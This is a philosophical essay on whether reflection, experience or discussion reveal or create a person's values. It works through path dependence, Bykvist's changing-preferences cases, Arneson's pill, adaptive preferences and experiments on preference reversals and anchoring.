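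Reflection on values needs something besides facts, such as empathy, calm or a way of weighing arguments, and each of these additions brings in a value judgement that the facts don't supply. For example, many philosophers favour reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. She then has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a judgement she feels sure of. In physics, we may favour simple theories because they have often turned out to be true. If there is no independent truth about values, that record gives her no reason to favour simple values.

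It also seems odd to ignore what the person thinks of the procedure. Few people deciding whether to put down an old dog would ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith finds it hard to say why the answer to the same question should have more authority for humans. One difference is that people, unlike dogs, can care how they make up their minds.

This suggests we should go by the person's actual attitudes. Ruth might trust what she decides at her kitchen table more than what she decides at a concert. Calm reflection would then have authority over her because she grants it. But she might be as torn about how to decide as about what to decide. Telling her to choose the method by the best method wouldn't help, just as a committee that disagreed about voting rules couldn't settle the matter by voting under the best rules.

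An even bigger problem is that her present views about procedure become infallible, because she would use them to judge all her other attitudes and have no way to judge the views themselves. Suppose she lists the pros and cons of keeping her oldest friend, and the cons win. She could conclude that the friend must go or that something is wrong with the lists. People often criticise a method because of its results, but the theory would forbid this. Other people might choose methods that exclude unwelcome facts from the start. We would like to say that they wouldn't have chosen those methods if they had known more.

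But that remark relies on their idealised attitudes, and we still haven't said how to idealise them. If the right method is the one Ruth would choose after reflecting in the right way, the account is circular. We could require only that people who go through a method approve of it afterwards, but far too many methods would pass. The altruist who reads the novel is glad she read it, and someone who had been brainwashed thoroughly enough would be grateful for the brainwashing.

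Carlsmith looks for a mixture of actual and idealised attitudes, but can't find a place to stop reflecting. Ten copies of him could think for a thousand years, with ten more checking each step. But a hundred copies could think for a billion years, and wherever they stopped, a longer check might reveal a mistake. In ordinary life, we stop when more thought isn't worth the trouble. Someone who says that the output of the ideal process makes things valuable can't do this, because the output would then depend on when she got tired. Endless checking is therefore a much bigger problem for using reflection to define a person's values than for using it to improve them.

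### When the order matters

The previous worries would matter less if every careful procedure for reflecting on values reached the same conclusions. One reason to doubt this is path dependence, where the conclusions depend on the order of the steps.

Suppose Ruth plans to spend a year in an orchestra and a year alone in a cottage with her viola before she decides how to live. We can record her leaning as a number that starts at 0, positive if she values company more and negative if she values solitude more. The orchestra moves her 2 points towards company, or only 1 if she already leans towards solitude, because she then finds the other players noisy. The cottage moves her 2 points towards solitude, or only 1 if she already leans towards company, because she then finds it lonely.

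If she joins the orchestra first, her preference goes from 0 to 2 and then to 1, and she ends up preferring company. If she goes to the cottage first, it goes from 0 to −2 and then to −1, and she ends up preferring solitude. In both cases she has had the same two experiences and learned nothing false. Further reflection that repeated them in the same order would widen the gap, leaving her at 10 or −10 after ten rounds.

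The result depends on an early experience changing how she responds to a later one. If each year moved her 2 points whenever it came, she would end at 0 in either order. Order probably matters for some real experiences and not others. Learning a train timetable before a bus timetable is unlikely to change anyone's values, but meeting one friend before another might.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines conditions in which people could test for such effects. A thinker stays in a comfortable mansion by a lake, with a brilliant adviser and the power to run experiments on simulated copies of herself. One copy could read the philosopher Derek Parfit before the blog LessWrong, and another could do the reverse. If both copies ended with the same values, she could stop worrying about the order. Otherwise, she would learn that the order mattered but not which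 copy to believe.

The mansion would affect her values as well. If she lived there alone, loneliness might distort her thinking. If she brought people she loved, she might drift towards their values or try to impress them. With nothing to compete for, she might reflect more honestly, but she might also adopt values that could never motivate her in ordinary life. Gloor points out that some people devote their lives to a cause because they feel desperate about urgent problems. With the rest of the world paused, they might never come to care so much. Every setting involves such conditions, so someone has to choose them before the reflection starts.

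Gloor describes a person's values as under-defined if different runs of the reflection process give very different results and nothing about the person makes one run the correct one. This can be a matter of degree. Ruth's love of music might survive every run, while her view of solitude changes from one to the next.

### Whether the routes might meet

One reply to these doubts is that reflection might converge if it goes on long enough, whatever procedure people use and whatever order they learn things in. This remains a hope, because nobody has carried human reflection nearly that far. Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable starting points might lead to the same end point or to several, each best by its own standard. He did not mind if there were several, provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. But judging which places are nice requires a standard, and the end points may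 not share one.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which each member adjusts their own views until they fit together. Although the model guarantees that every member reaches an equilibrium and puts many constraints on how they deliberate, it was still surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Real people might do better or worse than the simulated ones, but the result counts against assuming that people who each reflect well will come to agree. Even if "growing up farther together" settled each person's values, humanity might still not share them.

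Another reply is that partial agreement may be enough. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats. Those would be mistakes for him, even if his possible selves disagreed about everything else. They might also all prefer any world that one of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection. This reply seems the most useful for ordinary purposes. If none of Ruth's reflective selves would spend every evening on videos, she can conclude that doing so is a mistake, even if she still can't tell how to divide her time between the orchestra and her friend.

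Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, part of *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), asks whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. Agreement alone would not be enough, since people might all converge on the same mistake, or see what was good and not care enough to act. If convergence is only partial, groups with different moral views might still be able to compromise and trade. Similarly, within one life, a Ruth who had come to love company and a Ruth who had come to love solitude could both accept rehearsals on Tuesdays and quiet weekends, without either having to persuade the other.

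Or we could tolerate vagueness. Useful words often have unclear boundaries, and a demand for exact definitions can stop any inquiry. This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody has specified how many years Ruth should reflect. It is weaker if a small change in the procedure would reverse her values, because then the vagueness affects the main question as well as borderline cases.

Gloor thinks that wagers on convergence have force only for people without firm convictions. Someone might argue for such a wager on the grounds that a person who ignores good reflection procedures misses the answer if they agree, and loses nothing by following one if they don't, since no outcome would then be better than any other. But someone who already cares deeply about something could lose it by following one arbitrary procedure among many, and that would be a loss by her present values.

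### Living with values that reflection leaves open

Richard Ngo would accept that some questions stay open. His idea of moral indefinability is that no ethical theory with the virtues we want, such as simplicity and precision, gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma. This is partly because people's evolved responses never formed a complete system, and partly because many moral judgements depend on concepts without exact boundaries. Nobody can draw a sharp line between a table, a bench and a big flat rock on stilts, and Ngo doubts that anyone will find precise criteria for boredom or contentment.

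In his view, appealing to idealised selves doesn't remove the difficulty, because an idealised self might consider the same arguments and decide to live with indefinability. He values reflection as a way of finding out what is best, but not as a definition of it. He suspects that people could complete ethics only by raising future generations without the intuitions that stand in the way, which he finds horrifying. So reflection may arrive at a tidy theory by discarding something that mattered. The opposite danger is that people will accept a question as indefinable when a little more thought would have answered it.

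Stuart Armstrong stays closer to what people want now. He starts with partial preferences, which are the judgements people make, or would make, in fairly normal situations, such as thinking they would like some sushi when they pass a restaurant. He leaves out preferences that people would form only after drugs or brain surgery, since almost anyone could come to endorse almost anything that way. For a similar reason, he leaves out what people would want after Yudkowsky's long extrapolation, unless they already wish to be guided by it.

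He then combines the partial preferences, giving stronger ones more weight. He adds up most of them, but for preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggests giving the most weight to whichever is least satisfied, much as Alexander's reader wanted to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Under this rule, a year that made Ruth a fine musician and a neglectful friend could rank below one in which she did fairly well at both.

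People's preferences about Armstrong's method can change it, and strong ones can change it completely. Armstrong admits that how strong they must be is somewhat arbitrary. He aims for an adequate result because he doesn't believe a best one exists. A critic worried about people whose preferences about their own preferences are terrible. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would rely more on their ordinary preferences. But deciding which cases those are requires a value judgement from outside the person, which Carlsmith had shown to be hard to avoid.

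Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. He imagines someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has that information, her rule is to do whatever she would do in her present situation, so she still has to choose. Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar point, denying that people's extrapolated wishes had any moral authority over them. He wanted people to invent their own philosophies, because if they only ever consulted their extrapolated selves, those selves might also have no way of answering a question except by consulting extrapolated selves.

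A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, along with the parts of him that would lead to it. An obvious objection is that a choice is arbitrary if it answers to no standard. Carlsmith has no complete answer, but he points out that the person making this choice isn't indifferent, as someone picking between two identical tins in a shop would be. Such a choice can still rest on a false belief. If the rehearsal hall is cold, for example, Ruth's decision to value it won't make it warm.

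Carlsmith still takes advice from imaginary versions of himself. He greatly trusts one of them, a ghost that can go anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost copies itself, builds a civilisation and redesigns its own mind, he continues to wish it well but becomes less confident in its values. Eventually, judging whether it has gone wrong is more like making a decision than finding a fact. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of distance, except that Carlsmith doubts whether the most distant selves can still be right or wrong about him.

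Gloor takes a position between discovery and creation, and considers how much people should leave to later reflection. He thinks it makes sense to wait if someone has tried to form a view and is still unsure, or suspects she has misunderstood the options. It is a mistake to wait only because every choice feels a bit arbitrary, since that feeling may never go away. It is also a mistake to settle early on the grounds that nobody can be wrong about her own values, or that a rational person must have a complete utility function. A good reason to settle early is that a conviction feels too important to expose to influences one might not be able to resist. On these grounds, Ruth could leave open how much music she wants in her life and still refuse any course of reflection that was likely to make her lose her friend. But an American of 1800 could have protected his convictions in the same way,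 including some that he should have given up.

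## How to judge a preference after it has changed

An American of 1800 would have judged the next two centuries by his own convictions, but his descendants judged them by convictions shaped by those centuries. The same thing can happen within one life. If Ruth's preferences set the standard for what is good for her, the standard changes when her preferences do. After ten years in the orchestra she might be glad she joined, and after ten more years of videos she might be glad she stayed at home, so it isn't obvious which verdict should count.

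### Regret either way

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own falls short, and prefer being single. If she stays single, she will have less exacting standards and prefer being married. Bykvist assigns numbers to the attitudes in a case like this, with a positive number for favouring a life, a negative number for disliking it, and 0 for indifference.

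| | How she rates married life | How she rates single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Suppose she is single now and already has the views in the bottom row. Her present preferences favour marriage by 8 to 6, but she will lose them if she marries. *The Desire Machine* points out that people's present preferences count against almost any change in what they want, because people who stop wanting something usually stop pursuing it. By the standard of present preferences, we should never have given up the wants we had at age five.

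If a woman would regret marrying but would also regret staying single, her future preferences don't settle which she should choose.

She could instead go by whatever preferences she ends up with. But if she marries, single life will have been better, and if she stays single, marriage will have been better. Bykvist objects that this makes deliberation pointless, because she would need to know what she was going to do before she could work out what she should do, and by then she would have nothing left to decide. We could avoid this by judging every possible life by the preferences she has in the real world, but then we would judge a life that would have transformed her by tastes she wouldn't have had in it.

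Bykvist thinks there is a more basic problem than which vantage point to choose, because two seemingly safe principles conflict. The first is that a life is good for a person exactly when she would favour it while living it. The second is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

Swapping the numbers in the top row means that if she marries, she rates married life 0 and single life −2. She then prefers married life whether or not she marries, so the second principle implies that marriage is better for her. But she would be indifferent to married life if she married, and would favour single life if she stayed single, so the first principle implies that single life is good for her and married life isn't. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so we have to give up one of the principles.

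More information may not help, because some preferences don't depend on whether the person will keep them. Someone who now wants to be honest in old age wants it even if she will be a contented liar by then. By contrast, some people want to be married only if they would still want it once they were married, so learning that they wouldn't would change their minds.

Bykvist rejects the second principle, partly because it can also produce a circle. Suppose a woman could live in Leeds, Cork or Oslo. In Leeds, she would rank Oslo first, then Leeds, then Cork. In Cork, her ranking would be Leeds, Cork, Oslo, and in Oslo it would be Cork, Oslo, Leeds. She would prefer Leeds to Cork whether she lived in Leeds or Cork, Cork to Oslo whether she lived in Cork or Oslo, and Oslo to Leeds whether she lived in Oslo or Leeds. The principle therefore implies that Leeds is better for her than Cork, Cork better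 than Oslo, and Oslo better than Leeds, even though her ranking in each city is coherent.

His solution is to let each possible self judge only the life she leads. These judgments are on the diagonal of the table, −2 for the married woman and 6 for the single one. She should therefore stay single, even though she will always wish she had married. Bykvist (2006) also concluded in *Prudence for Changing Selves* that how good a life is for her doesn't depend on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it.

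The rule requires us to compare the attitudes of different selves, which may be hard if both like their lives. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. In the marriage case we hardly need such a comparison, because one self dislikes her life and the other likes hers.

Bykvist later applied the same idea to different periods of a single life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, challenges this with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which someone has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. The young self rates the adventure 10 and the quiet −5, while the old self rates the adventure −3 and the quiet 7. Bykvist's rule counts only the 10 and the 7. Moreno thinks this is plausible if the young self's −5 means only that she would hate a quiet life now. But if she hates the fact that she will end up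 living quietly, then something she cares about goes badly, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore it just because it happens later.

This objection seems right, but it is weaker in the marriage case, where one of the two lives never happens. The single woman may regret not marrying, but that regret is part of her single life, and Bykvist assumes her score of 6 already includes it.

### Wanting whatever happens

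Bykvist leaves open what to say about creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* takes up this question for preference utilitarians, who think we should satisfy preferences as much as possible overall. That could mean changing people's preferences as well as the world.

Changing a preference is sometimes sensible. In one of Zinke's examples, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons couldn't improve. Her parents could encourage an interest in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. Later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants one by the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so they can't both be satisfied unless one of them changes their preference.

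Ann might object that she doesn't want anyone to interfere with her dream of being a pop star. Zinke replies that her parents could change this second-order preference first, and then the dream. The reply works, but it also shows that second-order preferences give a person little protection if other people can change them too.

Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she passionately wants it to be even. If satisfaction is all that matters, we should plug everyone into this machine. Her life would also rate very highly under Bykvist's rule, since she would favour it as strongly as anyone can. *The Desire Machine*, which describes a similar device, points out that she would have no motive to change anything and would become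 lethargic.

Zinke considers the principle that we should satisfy the preferences people already have and change them only when they can't be satisfied. This principle would keep us out of the machine, and it gives the right answers for Ann and her husband. But someone who cares only about the amount of satisfaction has no reason to favour existing preferences. The reasons that come to mind are about autonomy and identity, and Zinke sees no natural place for them in a purely preference-utilitarian theory.

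### Arneson's pill

Richard Arneson imagined a pill, something smaller than Zinke's machine. In his example, he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would painlessly remove these desires and make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He could easily get all of these, so the pill would increase the satisfaction in his life as a whole.

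Suppose his satisfied desires add 90 to his total and his frustrated ones subtract 20, leaving 70. After the pill, his new desires add 120. His old desires go unsatisfied, and if we still count them, they subtract 30, leaving 90. On a view that adds up satisfaction, he should therefore take the pill. Losing Sam counts against the pill, but enough television can outweigh it. John Rawls objected that such views make people ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever this promises more satisfaction overall.

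The political theorist Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that desire theorists could avoid this by favouring satisfying the desires people already have and staying neutral about creating and satisfying new ones. The 120 would then not count, and the pill would score −30, compared with 70 for his present life.

But once he has taken the pill, his new desires are the only ones he has. A nurse looking after him would surely do him a favour by switching on the television. So we seem to need a rule that gives his new desires no weight when he is deciding whether to take the pill and full weight afterwards. How well his life is going would then depend on who was judging it and when.

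Giving no credit for new desires, even when they are satisfied, also has odd results in ordinary life. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) describes someone who prefers Japanese food and has never eaten Burmese. If she tried Burmese food, she would come to want it far more than she now wants Japanese food, which seems a good reason to try it. The paper also describes a man who badly wants to be taller but can't be. He would be better off if he came to like his height.

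A compromise that counts new frustrated desires against a change, but gives new satisfied ones no weight, has implausible results for a newborn baby. She has no long-term desires, so almost everything she will ever want is new. If she grows up to have a thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated one, the compromise counts her future as slightly worse than nothing. Few people would accept this, though the philosopher Christoph Fehige accepts something close to it. He holds that frustrated desires are bad for people but satisfied ones are never good in themselves.

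Yu prefers to keep judging by total satisfaction and to look for desires that the example leaves out. Most people in Arneson's position would also want to keep the desires central to who they are, to avoid having their minds artificially changed, and to live a meaningful life. The pill frustrates all of these desires. This probably explains much of our reluctance to take the pill, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a pill that provided enough new satisfaction would still produce a higher total.

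In *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, Heathwood (2024) argues that, in terms of self-interest, changing one's desires to fit the world is just as good as changing the world to fit them. He is replying to Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She could now become one, or she could take a pill that would make her want to remain a pilot as much as she now wants to be an astronaut. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be a mistake.

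Heathwood also considers a version of the case in which a little more thought, rather than a pill, would lead Faith to prefer being a pilot, although she would learn nothing new. Few people would say that she ought to stop thinking. His next example involves no glamour or long-held ambition. A man called Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white but would come to prefer grey if he kept thinking, and he will be happy with either. It doesn't seem to matter whether he stops thinking now.

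In another of Heathwood's cases, Steven is too depressed to care about the weather now or about whether he will like it later. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him love cold weather and the other would make him love warm weather. He should obviously take the first, although he doesn't yet have the preference it would give him.

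These cases show that satisfying new preferences can be worth something, but not that new satisfaction can always make up for the loss of an old attachment. Riesen isn't attached to white house paint the way Arneson is attached to Sam, because part of loving someone seems to be an unwillingness to swap them for something equally satisfying.

*The Desire Machine* instead weights satisfaction by how fitting the desire is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting. Satisfying a desire for injustice, or for things to stay exactly as they are, would then add little or nothing to a person's well-being. What is worth wanting can vary between creatures, so a dog's desire for dog food is fitting and its owner's usually isn't. But Arneson would need a standard beyond his own desires to explain why mindless work is less worth wanting than philosophy. The paper acknowledges that this gives up the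 idea that what is good for him depends only on what he wants.

### Sour grapes

People also adapt their desires without a pill. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a political theorist, used the story in 1983 to describe how people adjust their preferences to limited options without noticing. He distinguished this from deliberately shaping one's own character. If the orchestra turned Ruth down and she found the next day that she had never liked orchestras, she would be like the fox. If a place then opened up and her enthusiasm returned, we would suspect that the rejection had produced her dislike.

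Such adaptation is a problem for anyone who uses satisfaction to measure how well people are doing. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them, so 40% of her wants are satisfied. If she gives up on the other six, the figure rises to 100%, although she has only what she had before.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty or oppression learn to take pleasure in small comforts and to want only what seems possible. A government that went by their satisfaction might conclude that they needed very little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women in India who accepted lower pay than men, or violence at home, as part of a woman's lot. Both proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as eating enough, going to school and moving about safely.

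This is a reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure, but it doesn't show that every adapted preference is a mistake. Donald Bruckner argued that people can have good reason to adapt, and that an adapted preference deserves weight if the person would endorse it on reflection. Zinke cites him to support the view that Ann should give up her dream of being a pop star. She could choose to spend her time on something she can do and still admire pop music, unlike the fox, who believes the grapes are sour.

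Serene Khader, a philosopher who has written about aid programmes for women, argued that outsiders often misread preferences formed under bad conditions. A woman who eats after her husband and sons, for example, may want more food but also need the goodwill of the relatives who control the house. Outsiders may mistake this trade-off for a preference for less food. Lecturing her on self-respect won't give her better options. Khader still thinks that some preferences formed under bad conditions conflict with a person's basic flourishing. She would have aid workers find out what people think and try to change such preferences with them.

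Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar good life for a bad one. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. If we assume their lives must be bad, nothing they tell us can count as evidence that we're wrong. One reasonable check is to change a person's options before trying to change their preference. If the woman eats more once her relatives have less power over her, she probably wanted more all along. If she doesn't, we have less reason to think we know her wants better than she does.

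### Choosing to become someone else

Ruth has better options than the fox. She can join the orchestra or not, but if she joins, she may come to care about different things. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Some experiences also teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise. In Paul's best-known example, all your friends have become vampires. They tell you it is wonderful, but that you can't understand what it is like until you become one.

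Paul thinks that a couple deciding whether to have a first child often can't picture what it will be like to love a child they haven't met, and can't rely on their present preferences because parenthood may change those preferences. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

This fits some choices well. Ruth might join the orchestra partly because she is curious about who she would become. But she might be equally curious about who she would become on heroin, so she can't use curiosity alone to decide which discoveries are worth making. Other people's experience gives her some guidance, as it does with heroin, but she can't learn from it exactly how she would feel.

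Agnes Callard, also a philosopher, thinks Paul puts too much weight on a single moment of decision. In her account of aspiration, people gradually learn to value something by acting as if they already did. For example, a student on a music appreciation course may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She knows she doesn't yet hear what others hear in it, and she wants to. She listens partly for the chocolate and partly for a value she only dimly understands but expects to understand better later.

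This description suits Ruth better than Paul's does, because she has played the viola before and has some idea of what she is missing. It also shows how joining the orchestra differs from taking a pill that would make her love it. At each rehearsal she can check whether the music is what she hoped for, whereas the pill would make her feel that it was. But a boy who wants to become a gangster can aspire in the same way, by imitating older criminals until he admires what they admire. He may think at each step that he is learning to see more clearly. So Callard's account helps explain how people can reasonably work towards values they don't yet have, but it doesn't explain which values deserve the effort.

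In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person deciding whether to change as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. He gives each self a weight and scores an option by the weighted average of the utilities those selves assign to it.

Suppose Ruth's selves rate each option from 0 to 10. The schoolgirl who loved the viola gives the orchestra 9 and the videos 2. Ruth now gives the orchestra 4 and the videos 6. If she joins, her future self will give the orchestra 8. If she stays at home, her future self will give the videos 7. She assigns a weight of 0.2 to her past self, 0.5 to her present self and 0.3 to her future self:

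Orchestra: 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.2

Videos: 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.5

She should join the orchestra. But if she gives no weight to her past self and 0.7 to her present one, the orchestra scores 5.2 and the videos 6.3, so she should stay at home. If she gives all the weight to her future self, the orchestra scores 8 and the videos 7, as under Bykvist's rule, so she should join.

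The method can also account for uncertainty. Suppose that joining will make Ruth love the orchestra with probability *p*, and that otherwise her future self will rate it only 2. Her future self's expected rating is then 2 + 6*p*. With the original weights, the orchestra's score is 3.8 + 0.3 × (2 + 6*p*) = 4.4 + 1.8*p*, which exceeds 5.5 only if *p* is above about 0.61. She may not know *p*, but she can ask how many people who joined after a long break are still playing.

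Suppose Ruth were offered a pill that would make her love staring at a wall. Her future self would rate this life 10, and her past and present selves would rate it 0. With the original weights, the pill scores only 3. But if her future self has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the pill scores 8 and beats the orchestra, which scores 7.7. This matters because a young woman who counted every year of her adult life equally would give most of the weight to her future. She could protect her present attachments by giving more weight to selves who share them, but then her schoolgirl self would also lose influence if Ruth's interest in music had faded enough.

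The method gives an exact answer once Ruth has chosen the weights and a common scale, but choosing those means facing much of the original problem again. Its main advantage is that she has to state how much she owes to each self. Paul would probably doubt that she can know the future ratings at all. That doubt is stronger for a first child than for an orchestra she could visit next Tuesday.

### Tests for a legitimate change

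Even if we can't say which self is right, we might be able to say whether the change happened in an acceptable way. Consent is an obvious test. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wants to want to work. He goes through conditioning that gives him this desire, and most of us would probably accept it as his own. But Zinke's reply to Ann shows how someone could get around this test. If he can change Ruth's second-order preferences first, she will gladly consent to whatever he does next. Consent also isn't always necessary, since parents teach children to love reading before they are able to agree to it.

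Understanding what a change is, how it works and what it will do to you doesn't by itself make the change legitimate, because someone could explain Faith's pill to her in perfect detail and then force her to take it. And if we required complete understanding, almost nobody could legitimately become a parent.

Reversibility limits the damage from a mistake. If Ruth can leave the orchestra after a term, she needs less certainty before she joins. But software that secretly altered her tastes every evening would still wrong her, even if the effect wore off by morning. An antidote to Arneson's pill might be useless, because once he had taken the pill he wouldn't want the antidote. Some good changes, such as learning to read, are also impossible to undo.

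The last test is whether the person endorses the change afterwards. Policymakers sometimes use this test to defend nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, as automatic enrolment in a pension does. Pettigrew reports that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to this defence in 2019. If a nudge leads to a transformative experience, the person may approve of it only because it changed her values, like the altruist whom a novel turned into an egoist. People can also fail this test without having done anything wrong. The woman in Bykvist's marriage case will wish she had chosen differently whether she marries or stays single, so the test would rule out both.

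The tests work better together, because a change that passes one will often fail another. Secret software fails consent and understanding, and a forced pill fails consent. Ruth's trial term would pass the first three if she joined freely, asked the other players what to expect and could leave at Christmas. She could apply the fourth then. But Arneson could take his pill and still pass all of them. He could read everything about it, choose it calmly, ask a friend to give him the antidote after a year, and then tell the friend that he had never been happier and wanted another dose. People who think that only his preferences matter would find it hard to say what had gone wrong, while others would say that he had lost Sam.

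## Experiments on whether thought, experience and discussion make preferences more consistent

Many proposals for improving preferences rely on what people would want after more thought, experience or discussion. Psychologists and economists can't test this over centuries, but they have given people an hour or a weekend of these and checked whether their preferences became more consistent.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

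In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of gambles like this one. The first gamble gives you a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise you lose $1. The second gives you an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise you lose $1.50. They are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the first but ask a higher price to sell the second.

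In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students chose between the gambles in six pairs and later priced each gamble separately. 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble. These gambles were imaginary, but the pattern also appeared among people betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments had been careless and ran their own version in 1979, with real payments, but the reversals persisted.

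The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the $16 prize, since both are amounts of money, and don't come down far enough. When they choose between the gambles, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper about AI systems that shape what their users want, cites such findings to argue that measuring a preference helps to form it. If so, these students may have had no definite preference between the gambles before anyone asked.

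### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

People's answers can also be consistent with each other and still have an arbitrary basis. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they wrote down the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something at that price. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

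The students may not have known much about keyboards, but in the next experiment people knew exactly what they were pricing. The 132 participants, most of them students, first listened to a piercing noise for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times for each length. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, but the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. The gap did not noticeably shrink over the nine rounds.

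Bidding in groups did not remove the effect of an arbitrary starting amount. When 53 students bid against each other in groups of six to eight, the bids within each group drew closer together, but bids in the groups that had started from a dollar stayed far higher than in those that had started from 10 cents. Everyone in a group had the same starting amount, so students who looked to the others for guidance had no independent reference point.

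The order of the suggested payments mattered too. Another 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own suggested payment. Students who were given suggestions of 10, 50 and then 90 cents asked for about 45 cents for the last noise, while those given the reverse order asked for 63 cents, even though their last suggestion was the lowest. Both groups had by then seen the same three sums, so this is a small case of path dependence.

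These results undermine the inference, which economists often make, that people who buy in an orderly way are acting on real preferences. Suppose a student has only a vague idea that an ordinary bottle of wine is worth between $5 and $30 to her. She is asked whether she would pay $25, because her social security number ends in 25, and she happens to say yes. To be consistent, she now has to offer more than $25 for a better bottle. If her number had ended in 08, she might have priced both bottles much lower and been just as consistent. In either case, no money pump could take money from her. Her later answers would fit her first one whether she had a settled preference or had made up the first answer and remembered it.

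Some kinds of order don't even require memory. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who bought at random from what they could afford would still, on average, buy less of something when its price rose. If a shopper has $12 and coffee is $2 a packet, she can buy up to six packets. If she picks a number from zero to six at random, she will buy three on average. If the price doubles, she can afford at most three and will buy 1.5 on average. Her purchases respond to price as textbooks predict, although she has no preference about coffee.

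In a version of the experiment with longer noises and higher payments, 90 students also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The arbitrary starting number changed their prices but not their rankings. They may have known how unpleasant the noise was but not how to convert that into dollars. In other cases people seem to know less. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports three studies in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even when they could sample it. One of the experiences was hearing a professor read poetry. Students who had first considered paying to attend offered money, while those who had first considered being paid demanded it. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings.

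The size of these effects is in doubt. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the piercing noise in 2014 and found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. If they are right, people's prices are less arbitrary than the first experiments suggested. The evidence for this would be that the starting number made little difference, not that the prices were orderly.

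### Changing the choice or dropping the rule

Someone who learns that her choices break a rule of consistency can change a choice or decide that the rule isn't worth following. The most disputed case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In it, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You can take $1 million whichever ticket you draw, or you can gamble. If you gamble, ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay $5 million and the rest pay $1 million. A second version is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing whether you gamble or not.

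Many people take the sure million in the first problem and gamble in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage defended. Under it, tickets 12 to 100 shouldn't affect your choice, because within each problem they pay the same whatever you choose, and the two problems are otherwise identical. When Allais gave Savage problems of this kind, Savage broke the rule too. After thinking about it, he changed his answer and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought this wasn't an error, because certainty can be worth something in itself.

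In 1974, Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 students problems like these, with imaginary money, and then showed each student an argument against their choices. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern afterwards. Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Before reading the arguments, 60 people broke the rule, and afterwards 61 did. The arguments persuaded 32 people who had broken the rule to follow it, but they also persuaded 33 who had followed it to break it, so the group was no more consistent than before.

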